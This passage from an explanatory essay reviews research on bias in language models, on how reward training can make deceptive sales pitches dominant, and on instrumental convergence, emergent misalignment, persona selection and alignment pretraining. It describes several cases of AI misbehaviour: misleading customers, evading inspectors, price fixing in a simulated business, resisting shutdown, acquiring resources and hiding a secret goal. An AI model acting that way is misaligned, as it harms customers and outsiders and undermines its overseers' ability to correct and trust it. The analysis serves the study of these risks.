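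The models were 68 per cent more likely to apply "corrupt" to tenants who spoke Nigerian Pidgin, and more than twice as likely to apply "foreign" to neighbours who did. Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, attracted fewer negative adjectives than American English, so the bias was not simply against Nigerians. Some of the results look more like errors than prejudice. For roommates who spoke Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely, which fits no stereotype. The Pidgin sentences also came from a language model, though two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.

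The way someone asks the question matters too. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate tweets on 12 traits, first separately and then in pairs. Seeing both versions together widened the gaps for most traits, and in DeepSeek-V3 the standardised gap grew by 52 per cent on average. This is a worrying result for hiring, where a model would often rank applicants against each other. Naming the dialect didn't help either. In the paired test it made the gap larger in two of the models, which is hard to square with the idea that training has taught models to behave well whenever race comes up openly. (Naming a dialect isn't quite the same as naming a race, though.)

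### Whose values the text carries

A model can also fail people without disparaging them, by treating one group's outlook as everyone's. *The Homogenizing Engine* (2026), a review by Yalda Daryani and others in Morteza Dehghani's group at the University of Southern California, describes the outlook of current models as WHELM: Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. USC Dornsife, their college, quotes Daryani as saying that AI is "deciding what sounds polite, what sounds clear, even what counts as a good answer".

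According to the Polish technology magazine CHIP's summary of the review, people who fit the description write a large share of the English-language internet, and models trained on it favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community when asked for moral advice. When asked in other languages for examples of traditions, the models often cite American holidays and Hollywood films. Later training may add to the skew, since companies often teach raters around the world to apply a single Western standard.

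Much of the evidence for such claims comes from comparing models' answers with surveys of different populations. The psychologist Mohammad Atari, quoted in IT Brief New Zealand, says that models get the moral values of the United States, Belgium and Germany mostly right but systematically misjudge the norms of Egypt and Turkey.

Many people, including many Egyptians and Turks, would welcome an adviser that puts freedom before authority, and a liberal outlook isn't a vice in the way that cruelty is. It becomes a problem when a model misjudges what people believe, or when it answers a question about caring for an elderly father as if every family agreed about what children owe their parents. The first problem is a factual error, which more text from the neglected places might fix. The second involves a choice between values, which developers would have to make however much data they had.

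### Errors in moral choices

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tests for two systematic errors of judgement. One is omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would have a better result. The other is a tendency to favour one answer, "yes" or "no", whatever the question.

In one study, researchers gave models 22 realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against better consequences, both groups showed omission bias, a tendency to favor inaction over action, but it was stronger in the models.

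A second study reworded the dilemmas. For example, someone could ask whether Maya should report a colleague she has caught faking his expenses, or whether she should keep quiet about it. An adviser who answers "no" to both has told her to keep quiet and then to report him. In Cheung and colleagues' preprint, every model except GPT-4o leaned towards "no" in this way, while people did not. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

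If models simply copied people, they should not lean towards "no". Cheung and colleagues therefore compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. That seems plausible, because developers train chatbots to be cautious, and "no" and "do nothing" often sound cautious. This conclusion is a problem for the view that flaws come from human text. People and models both have an omission bias, but this doesn't prove that the models got it from people's writing.

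### Copying, exaggerating and hiding

People who call AI a mirror of humanity often mean that it copies us, and pretraining does push a model towards an accurate copy. Suppose 70 of every 100 writers would continue a sentence about a nurse with "she" and 30 with "he". A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61. Exaggerating the pattern by giving "she" 0.99 raises the average loss to about 1.39, so training pushes the model back towards 0.7.

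Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that predicting the next word inherently favours common patterns over rare ones. The calculation suggests that this is not quite true of training, but it can easily be true of use. If someone sets the model to give its most likely word every time, it writes "she" for all 100 nurses, and a 70 per cent majority becomes 100 per cent. The same thing happens whenever a program must give a single answer. This may be why some image-labelling systems showed more gender bias than their training data, a 2017 finding by Zhao and colleagues that *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports. Sourati and colleagues add that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models' writing even less varied.

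Later training can also remove a flaw from the answers that developers check but leave it elsewhere. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For direct questions about African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For dialect, it moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Since the two models may differ in other ways, this evidence is only suggestive.

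Bias that seems hidden may never have been addressed in training. If raters only saw answers about named groups, training shaped the model's answers to those questions without pushing it to change anything else. Abdullah and Orji cite work by Himelstein and colleagues, who examined the internal states of ten models and found biased preferences there before the models had produced any output. Alignment training had suppressed the expression of these preferences but left them in place. Whether the prejudice is hidden or was never addressed makes little difference to a job applicant.

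### Vallor's backward-facing mirror

In an interview with New Humanist (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls AI systems "mathematical mirrors of our minds". In her book *The AI Mirror*, as quoted in *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, she writes that mirrors also "magnify, occlude, and distort". Her main objection, which would apply even to a perfect mirror, is that a mirror made from records can only reflect what people have already done, and people who must decide what to do next may need to do something else.

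If the newest nurses at a hospital have always worked most of the night shifts, a manager who asks a model for a normal rota will most likely get one that gives them those shifts again, because that is what old rotas look like. A nurse who thinks this is unfair wants a reason for it, and the fact that hospitals have usually done it that way isn't one. Vallor worries that people who consult such a mirror often enough will stop asking for reasons. Lee (2025), reviewing the book for *Critical Inquiry*, says the danger is mistaking these projections of the past for an account of what people could become.

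The record also contains complaints about unfair rotas and reformers' written arguments, which a model can draw on if the manager asks for a fair rota instead of a normal one. People, too, have only the past to learn from. Vallor can answer that people care how their lives go and can reject what they have learned, while the models she compares to mirrors can do neither. Heylighen makes a similar point about organisms, though he is far more hopeful about what models learn from us.

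Vallor goes too far, however, when she writes that the algorithms are "mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the unsustainable patterns of the past" (quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of *The AI Mirror*). That roughly describes a base model continuing a familiar kind of document, but not GPT-4's direct answers about African Americans, which were more favourable than any stereotypes researchers had recorded in people, or the altruism that Cheung and colleagues found. Post-training can move a model away from the average of its training text, and whether that improves the model depends on what developers reward.

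### Are a model's flaws easier to correct?

One hopeful reply to this evidence is that developers can work on flaws that researchers can measure in a model, and that they have advantages nobody has with people. A model can forget an application it has just read and read it again in another dialect, thousands of times, which a human landlord can't do. Törnberg collected more than four million judgements in all. Once developers have corrected a model, every copy of it has the correction.

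The claim about measuring is well supported. The best evidence for the claim about correcting is the change in models' direct statements about Black people. These became more favourable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released about two years apart, while the human stereotypes in the studies that Hofmann and colleagues used became more favourable over nearly 80 years. The reversal in Törnberg's experiment with names also suggests that developers can change a model's behaviour considerably when they know which behaviour to change.

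Prejudice against dialects has proved harder to reduce. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give the African American English and standard English versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for the others, though the paper is inconsistent about which traits these were. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the models to be fair sometimes worked better than the extra training, but the results varied from run to run.

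Tools for correcting a model can have the same flaw. Haq and Saldías report that reward models often score texts in African American Language lower than they should. Developers who used such a reward model to make an assistant fairer could end up training it to prefer the standard dialect.

The evidence supports only a narrower reply, that developers can often correct the behaviour they measure, but the correction may not carry over to a different cue or a different way of asking. None of these studies compared correcting people with correcting models on the same task, so they can't show which is easier. Copying a corrected model spreads the correction, but it also spreads any flaw the developers missed. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager may be treated more fairly by the next, but all 19 models in Törnberg's study marked down the same dialect.

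## The view that training for success rewards harm to others

A model could be free of every prejudice in its training text and still learn to cheat customers, if cheating earned a higher score. People who expect this start from three premises: some harmful strategies raise the score, the harm to others doesn't lower it, and training makes a model repeat whatever scored well. They conclude that the model will learn the harmful strategy whatever values it started with.

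The agent that earns one point per kettle meets all three premises, since its false label wins sales and it loses no points when a buyer is disappointed. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of models trained to win over simulated audiences, notes that the public typically bears such harm, while the organisations using the models may answer for it only if they are found legally liable.

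Training for success doesn't reward harm to others in every task. A model rewarded for mathematical proofs has no customer to deceive, although it may still exploit a fault in the program that checks them. Selling, campaigning and negotiating are different because success depends on what another person believes or gives up.

### How a reward changes what a model does

When developers use reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

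$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Here *y* is a possible answer to a given request, *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, *p*(*y*) is the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number *β* sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small *β* lets the reward change the model a lot.

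At the best possible *p*, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes this condition as

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0,$$

where *λ* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for *p* gives

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

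and *Z* again just makes everything add up to one. Training therefore keeps the starting model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares this to updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. The same formula holds whether the score comes from human ratings or from an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

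Suppose a model writes sales pitches and its score is the chance that the customer buys. At the start, 99 per cent of its pitches are honest and score 0.50, and 1 per cent are misleading and score 0.56. (These numbers are invented.) With *β* = 0.02, the ratio of misleading to honest pitches after training is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{0.56-0.50}{0.02}\right)\approx 0.0101\times 20.1\approx 0.20,$$

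so about 17 per cent of pitches are now misleading. With *β* = 0.01 the exponential factor is about 403 instead of 20, and the misleading share rises to about 80 per cent. Sales rise from 50 to about 55 per hundred pitches. A manager who looked only at sales would think that the training had gone well.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same ratio to explain reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring). If the score ranks a worse image above a better one, training makes the worse image more likely. But the sales score may have no fault from the firm's point of view. The misleading pitches do sell more kettles, so measuring sales more accurately would not help the buyers.

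Developers sometimes train in rounds, starting each round from the model produced by the last. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), *k* rounds with the same *β* have the same theoretical optimum as one round with *β*/*k*. In the sales example, two rounds at 0.02 would raise the misleading share from 1 per cent to 17 per cent and then to 80 per cent, even though each round looked cautious. In the paper's experiments, however, training in rounds did better by the developers' true standard than lowering *β*.

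The formula describes the best solution, which real training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. The percentages in the example therefore don't predict how any real system will behave, but they show that a small advantage in score can make a rare behaviour the usual one.

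### What the starting model still decides

The conclusion that a model will learn the harmful strategy "whatever values it started with" is too strong. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that even pure reward maximisation chooses only among answers the starting model could already give. A model that had zero probability of producing the harmful strategy would therefore not learn it this way.

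But language models give almost any sentence some small probability, and in the formula a small starting probability is weak protection against misleading pitches. If they start at one in a hundred, they reach half of the total when *β* falls to about 0.013. If they start at one in a million, which is ten thousand times rarer, *β* has to fall to about 0.004, only about three times smaller.

Good starting values may protect better in real training than in the formula, because a model learns only from answers it actually tries. If it misleads once in a million pitches and practises on 100,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never misleads, which leaves training no misleading answer to reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a post about future AI that would learn somewhat as a brain does, says that an AI that understood its own training could deliberately avoid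 situations that would change what it wants. The post gives the example of never smoking so as not to acquire the desire to smoke. It warns that an AI with bad desires could also do this to escape correction.

So the starting values matter most when the harmful strategy is very rare, and exaggerated sales talk isn't rare in the training text.

### Goals that serve almost any other goal

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued more broadly in 2008 that a system that can plan may be harmful even if its goals are harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because then it could play no more chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy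 chess books and tutors. Omohundro expects the robot to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers are very careful.

The robot does not need to hate anyone to do this. Resources help with almost every goal, and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

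Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because these make success more likely across a wide range of goals and situations. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. After making the paperclips, it could use more resources to recount them, and then to check the count, as long as it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing to get the resources.

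Bostrom's most alarming conclusions concern a system without serious rivals, a qualification that popular versions of the argument often leave out. An agent among rivals of similar power may lose more than it gains by expanding, and he says that strategic considerations complicate its reasons for expanding in ways nobody fully understands.

This argument assumes an agent that already has a goal and works out what would help achieve it. The kettle argument assumes much less, because its agent could stumble on the false label, and training would make it more common even if the agent never worked out why the label sold kettles. The two arguments can also reinforce each other. If extra money or computing power raises the score in hundreds of training tasks, training may reward the habit of acquiring them in all those tasks.

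Heylighen thinks instrumental convergence fails because it assumes a utility function, a formula giving the value of every outcome, that no intelligent system could compute. This is his frame problem argument applied to planning. To remove every obstacle, a paperclip-making AI would have to list rust, termites, tree roots, nesting birds and many others, then find the best remedy for each. The remedies also interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces rust, and he thinks no amount of computing power would let the AI finish.

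Heylighen is right that no agent can do all this, but an agent can do harm without finding the best plan. He counts about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves in a chess game, more than there are particles in the universe, yet chess programs beat every human player by examining only the promising ones. People also get rich without first listing everything that might stop them. The objection therefore works against a perfect maximiser but has little force against an agent that is merely good at achieving its goals.

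Heylighen's stronger point is that a language model's shortcuts come from human text, so the steps it treats as plausible tend to be acceptable ones. But training for success changes which steps those are. In the sales example with *β* = 0.01, four out of five pitches are misleading, so a misleading pitch has become the plausible next step. Heylighen concedes this in his own warning about loopholes, and his objection does not refute any of the three premises of the kettle argument.

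The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a narrower objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. The agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, but Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources. This is a problem for the claim that almost any goal leads an agent to seek resources. It matters less for commercial agents, because firms don't pick their goals at random, and an agent that wants to sell kettles can use a larger advertising budget.

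### Races and selection between systems

Developers could refuse to train a model on sales alone, but some worry that competition will keep them from refusing. The usual source for this worry is Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which takes its name from a god said to have demanded child sacrifice, who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. According to Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, Alexander describes traps in which competitors race to the bottom, and Moloch stands for a system that persists although everyone in it hates it.

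In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If all of them run filters at $300 a month, they each earn $700. An owner who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every owner has the same incentive to do this, and if they all switch their filters off, they earn nothing again.

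Suppose two kettle firms train the sales model from the earlier example, one with *β* = 0.02 and the other with *β* = 0.01. The first firm, which is more cautious, makes about 51 sales per hundred pitches, and its rival makes about 55. If the cautious firm's managers fear for their jobs, they may allow more drift next time, even if they dislike misleading people. This helps explain why designers might leave harm to buyers out of the score even when they would prefer to include it.

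A race like this depends on customers not noticing. Kettle buyers discover the missing switch on the first morning, and an honest firm can then win them back. Someone who buys a vitamin pill for their memory may never find out whether it worked, so a firm that makes false claims about the pill is less likely to lose customers to an honest competitor.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extends the argument from firms to AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection can act on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems fit this description because developers make many variants, build new systems from the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that deceive and gain power, so he thinks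 selfish traits will spread. This could happen even if no training run rewarded harm, because customers also select systems when they decide which to keep.

Heylighen argues that customers select AI for being useful. Unless AI agents start copying themselves, he expects them to be more likely to flatter users slavishly than to act selfishly.

Today's market selects AI systems for their usefulness to users. This is a good reply to the claim that the market produces selfish AI systems, but it protects only the user. An agent that quietly fixes prices with its rivals is extremely useful to the shop that runs it, and shops that compare agents by profit will keep it. Selection for usefulness can therefore favour harm to outsiders even if no system cares about its own survival.

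### What training for results instils

The argument so far assumes that a model trained to sell ends up trying to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no one can count on this, because training selects for results, and many different motives can produce the same results during training. Their example is the human taste for sweetness, which evolved because evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but which people now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy.

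An agent trained to sell kettles might similarly end up wanting customers to say yes, or wanting something that has no human name. The reweighting formula can't settle which, since it gives the probabilities of answers and contains nothing about the motives behind them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore weakens any confident prediction that success training produces a ruthless seller, but it weakens the prediction of a reliably honest assistant just as much. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has replied that a system might be safe without having human-like motives.)

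*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats this as one of two opposite dangers. If training stops early, the system's desires may fit the reward badly and lead it to act unexpectedly in a new situation. If training continues, the desires fit the reward more closely, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive feedback from people might then force them to give it, for example by kidnapping their families. The post is about a kind of AI that nobody has built, and it offers no neat solution to this dilemma.

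### Cooperation in repeated games

Harming others can also be a losing strategy. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the best-known case for this with computer tournaments around 1980, which he later described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 5. A player always scores more in a single round by not cooperating, but the winning program in both tournaments was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

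A short calculation shows why the future matters. Suppose each round has a probability *w* of leading to another, and one player will never cooperate again after a betrayal. Cooperating throughout earns the other player an average of 3/(1 − *w*) points. Cheating from the start earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round. So cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-w}\ \geq\ 5+\frac{w}{1-w},\qquad\text{that is, when } w\geq\tfrac12.$$

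This reply is an objection to the premise that harmful strategies raise the score, and it succeeds when the victim can recognise the cheat, retaliate and expect to meet again. These conditions largely hold for a wholesaler who supplies the same shops every week, but not for a retailer whose customers buy a kettle every eight years. The score also has to cover the whole relationship. If developers score each sales pitch separately, *w* is zero in training, however loyal the real customers are.

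Repeated games can even make things worse for outsiders. Two sellers who meet in the market every day can keep prices high if each threatens to undercut the other for lowering its price. This is cooperation in Axelrod's sense, and buyers pay more because of it. When Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in a simulated business, it was cooperating with the other sellers. Axelrod's result gives a reason to expect peace between the players, who often don't include the customers.

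### Law and reputation

Another premise is that harming others doesn't lower the agent's score, and fines, lawsuits and bad reviews can make it false. In the sales example, misleading pitches score 0.06 points higher than honest ones on average. Suppose inspectors catch one misleading pitch in ten and each one caught loses 0.8 points. The expected penalty is 0.08, so misleading pitches now score 0.48 on average, below the honest ones. With *β* = 0.02, the same training that made misleading pitches more common now cuts their share from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

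An expected penalty below 0.06 would not be enough. At 0.05, misleading pitches would still have a small advantage, so training would still make them more common, but more slowly. The penalty also has to lower the score used in training. A fine imposed on the firm two years later does not change the model unless someone adds it to the reward, though the prospect of a fine may persuade managers to add a penalty.

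A penalty that depends on inspectors also rewards evading them. Suppose one pitch in a thousand misleads so cleverly that inspectors catch it a tenth as often as they catch clumsy ones, reducing its expected penalty from 0.08 to 0.008. With *β* = 0.01, training would almost eliminate the clumsy misleading pitches and raise the clever ones to about 15 per cent.

Bostrom sees a similar weakness in any good conduct that depends on its usefulness to the agent. An agent may keep its agreements while this serves its goal, but its behaviour can change at once if breaking them would serve the goal better.

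*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* tries to explain why people often behave well when nobody could catch them. Its author imagines a button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea, with no chance that anyone would ever know. He would refuse to press it because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour loses reward for such an act only if it gets caught. The post therefore considers rewards that depend partly on what the AI is thinking to be necessary for safe reinforcement learning. They are not sufficient, since curiosity is also such a reward and the author thinks it makes the problem worse.

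## Does the training text or the later training decide how a model behaves?

In the reweighting formula, both stages of training affect how the model behaves, but each request is treated separately. The formula can't be used to predict whether a model that learns to mislead kettle buyers will also give dishonest medical advice, because it doesn't connect answers that the same sort of person would give.

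### One character out of many

Marks and colleagues make that connection with the persona selection model, which they set out in the essay that contains Linda's story. During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by and about all sorts of people, fictional characters, and AIs, real and invented. Each character it can simulate is called a persona. Developers then lay out every conversation like a script between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. On this account, post-training mainly changes what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original, and they credit writers from 2022 onwards.

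Each training example works as evidence about that character. If an example answers request *x* with *y*, it favours the characters who would be likely to answer that way. Marks and colleagues explain this mostly in words, but it amounts to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the weight on character *c* before the example, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the chance that this character would give that answer. The sum in the denominator makes the new weights add up to one.

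They think post-training can do more than shift these weights. Small models trained on hard chess puzzles, for example, seem to have gained abilities they lacked before.

### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security holes. Marks and colleagues report that the model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad behaviour.

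Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the Assistant could be any of three programmers. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Character | Weight at the start | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Weight after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 98% | 1% | almost 0% |
| Careless programmer | 1.9% | 30% | 7% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 90% | 93% |

After five examples of insecure code, the saboteur has gone from a one-in-a-thousand chance to being by far the most likely character. Saboteurs wish people harm, so the model becomes more likely to express such wishes even in conversations unrelated to programming.

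This result depends on the middle row. Most people who write insecure code are in a hurry or don't know better, so the careless programmer starts with 95 per cent of the weight. If the careless programmer were as likely as the saboteur to write these particular answers, that share would not change, and training would produce an assistant that was incompetent but not malicious. The persona account would explain that outcome just as easily, so the observed result gives it only limited support.

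Another experiment is harder to interpret as evidence for the opposite view. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for most of the 1880s. Someone who uses those names is much more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century than today. If the model had otherwise kept writing like a modern person, the result would have been hard to explain with the persona account.

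Two research teams, Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, found that developers can prevent the spread with inoculation prompting, which keeps the same insecure code in the training examples but has the user explicitly ask for it. In the invented example, all three programmers might write insecure code 90 per cent of the time if someone asked them to. Bayes' rule then leaves their weights unchanged, because the code no longer distinguishes the saboteur from the other two. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

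Inoculation is limited because developers can only ask for bad behaviour they know about. If the persona account is right, a badly chosen success objective does more damage than the reweighting formula suggests. Rewarding an agent for putting a false label on a kettle would train it to write false labels and also give it evidence that it is the kind of character who lies.

### Human habits and shared features

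The behavioural evidence for the account is that models do things developers had no obvious reason to reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

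Some of these examples are weak evidence that a model simulates characters. Nearly everyone who has written about sugar is human, so any good text predictor would produce "our ancestors", whether or not it was simulating a character.

In a more revealing experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and began its private reasoning for it with a remark about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but it is a common example in writing about AI takeover. Heylighen made an exception for such writing in his own paperclip argument.

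Other evidence comes from features, which are patterns in a network's activity that respond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. Features found in a base model usually also work in the assistant built from it. Wang and colleagues found a feature they called the "toxic persona" in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. Strengthening this feature made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

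Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant sits at one end, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers shifted a model's activity toward the other end, it seemed to stop identifying itself as an AI. The same direction exists before post-training, when it appears to represent helpful people.

These findings are stronger evidence than the blazer example because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed too. The findings may still overstate the influence of pretraining. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find more features inherited from pretraining simply because these are easier to interpret than new ones. In one study, under 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model, but even a few features could have a large effect.

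Some behaviour doesn't look like anything a character would do. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", then apologised and agreed that it does. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and failing, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water would get it wrong in a character's dialogue. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any behaviour that seemed out of character.

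### Whether anything acts besides the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything a model does. If it did, developers would only need to give the Assistant a good character. On one view, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, with alien aims that it hides behind the Assistant. On the opposite view, it is more like an operating system, which runs the characters but has no aims of its own.

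They also describe a possibility in between. A model trained to keep users talking for as long as possible might learn a simple mechanism for switching to whichever character holds a given user's attention. None of the characters would be trying to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it were. Similarly, an agent trained to sell kettles could become a fellow tea-lover with one customer and a worried fire-safety expert with the next. Making each character kinder wouldn't remove the drive to sell, because that drive would come from the switching mechanism.

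Deception could arise the same way. If developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who knows and lies, or it could switch to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. The second character isn't lying, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system knows.

There is a little evidence on each side. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a cat poem without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would. Hidden aims might have shown up in this text, but none did. In another test, a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether the model would work out a simple dice probability (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to write the user's next word, gave "heads" a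 probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent, while its base model typically split such cases about evenly.

The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected someone else's line. The network itself might have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to every character. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter.

Marks and colleagues do accept that agency can arise without a persona. Networks trained only by reinforcement learning have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. More reinforcement learning therefore gives a language model more opportunity to develop aims that come from no character in its training text. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their account predicted behaviour any worse. But this is an impression from people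 at one company, and they think it could change.

### Pretraining on stories of good and bad AI

If the Assistant takes its traits from characters in the training text, text about AI should matter more than most. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When later told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training text contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model might likewise learn treachery from descriptions of treacherous AIs, a worry researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

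Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For one model, the researchers filtered out most documents that mentioned AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. For others, they added documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the text.

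The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to them. Every model then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 rated pairs of answers.

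The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The figures after post-training come from tests with no added instruction about how an assistant should behave.

| Text about AI | Covered questions, before post-training | Covered questions, after | Held-back questions, before | Held-back questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 35 | 40 | 29 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 31 | 22 | 25 |
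| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51 | 27 | 40 | 19 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67 | 45 | 60 | 38 |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74 | 46 | 68 | 39 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6 | 24 | 4 | 22 |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 1 | 15 | 1 | 13 |

A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice half the time. The 45 per cent rate for ordinary web text may therefore partly reflect a small model that couldn't tell the options apart, and the rise to 51 per cent is weak evidence of an effect. The 74 and 1 per cent results are much harder to explain by guessing, and both effects also appeared on the held-back questions.

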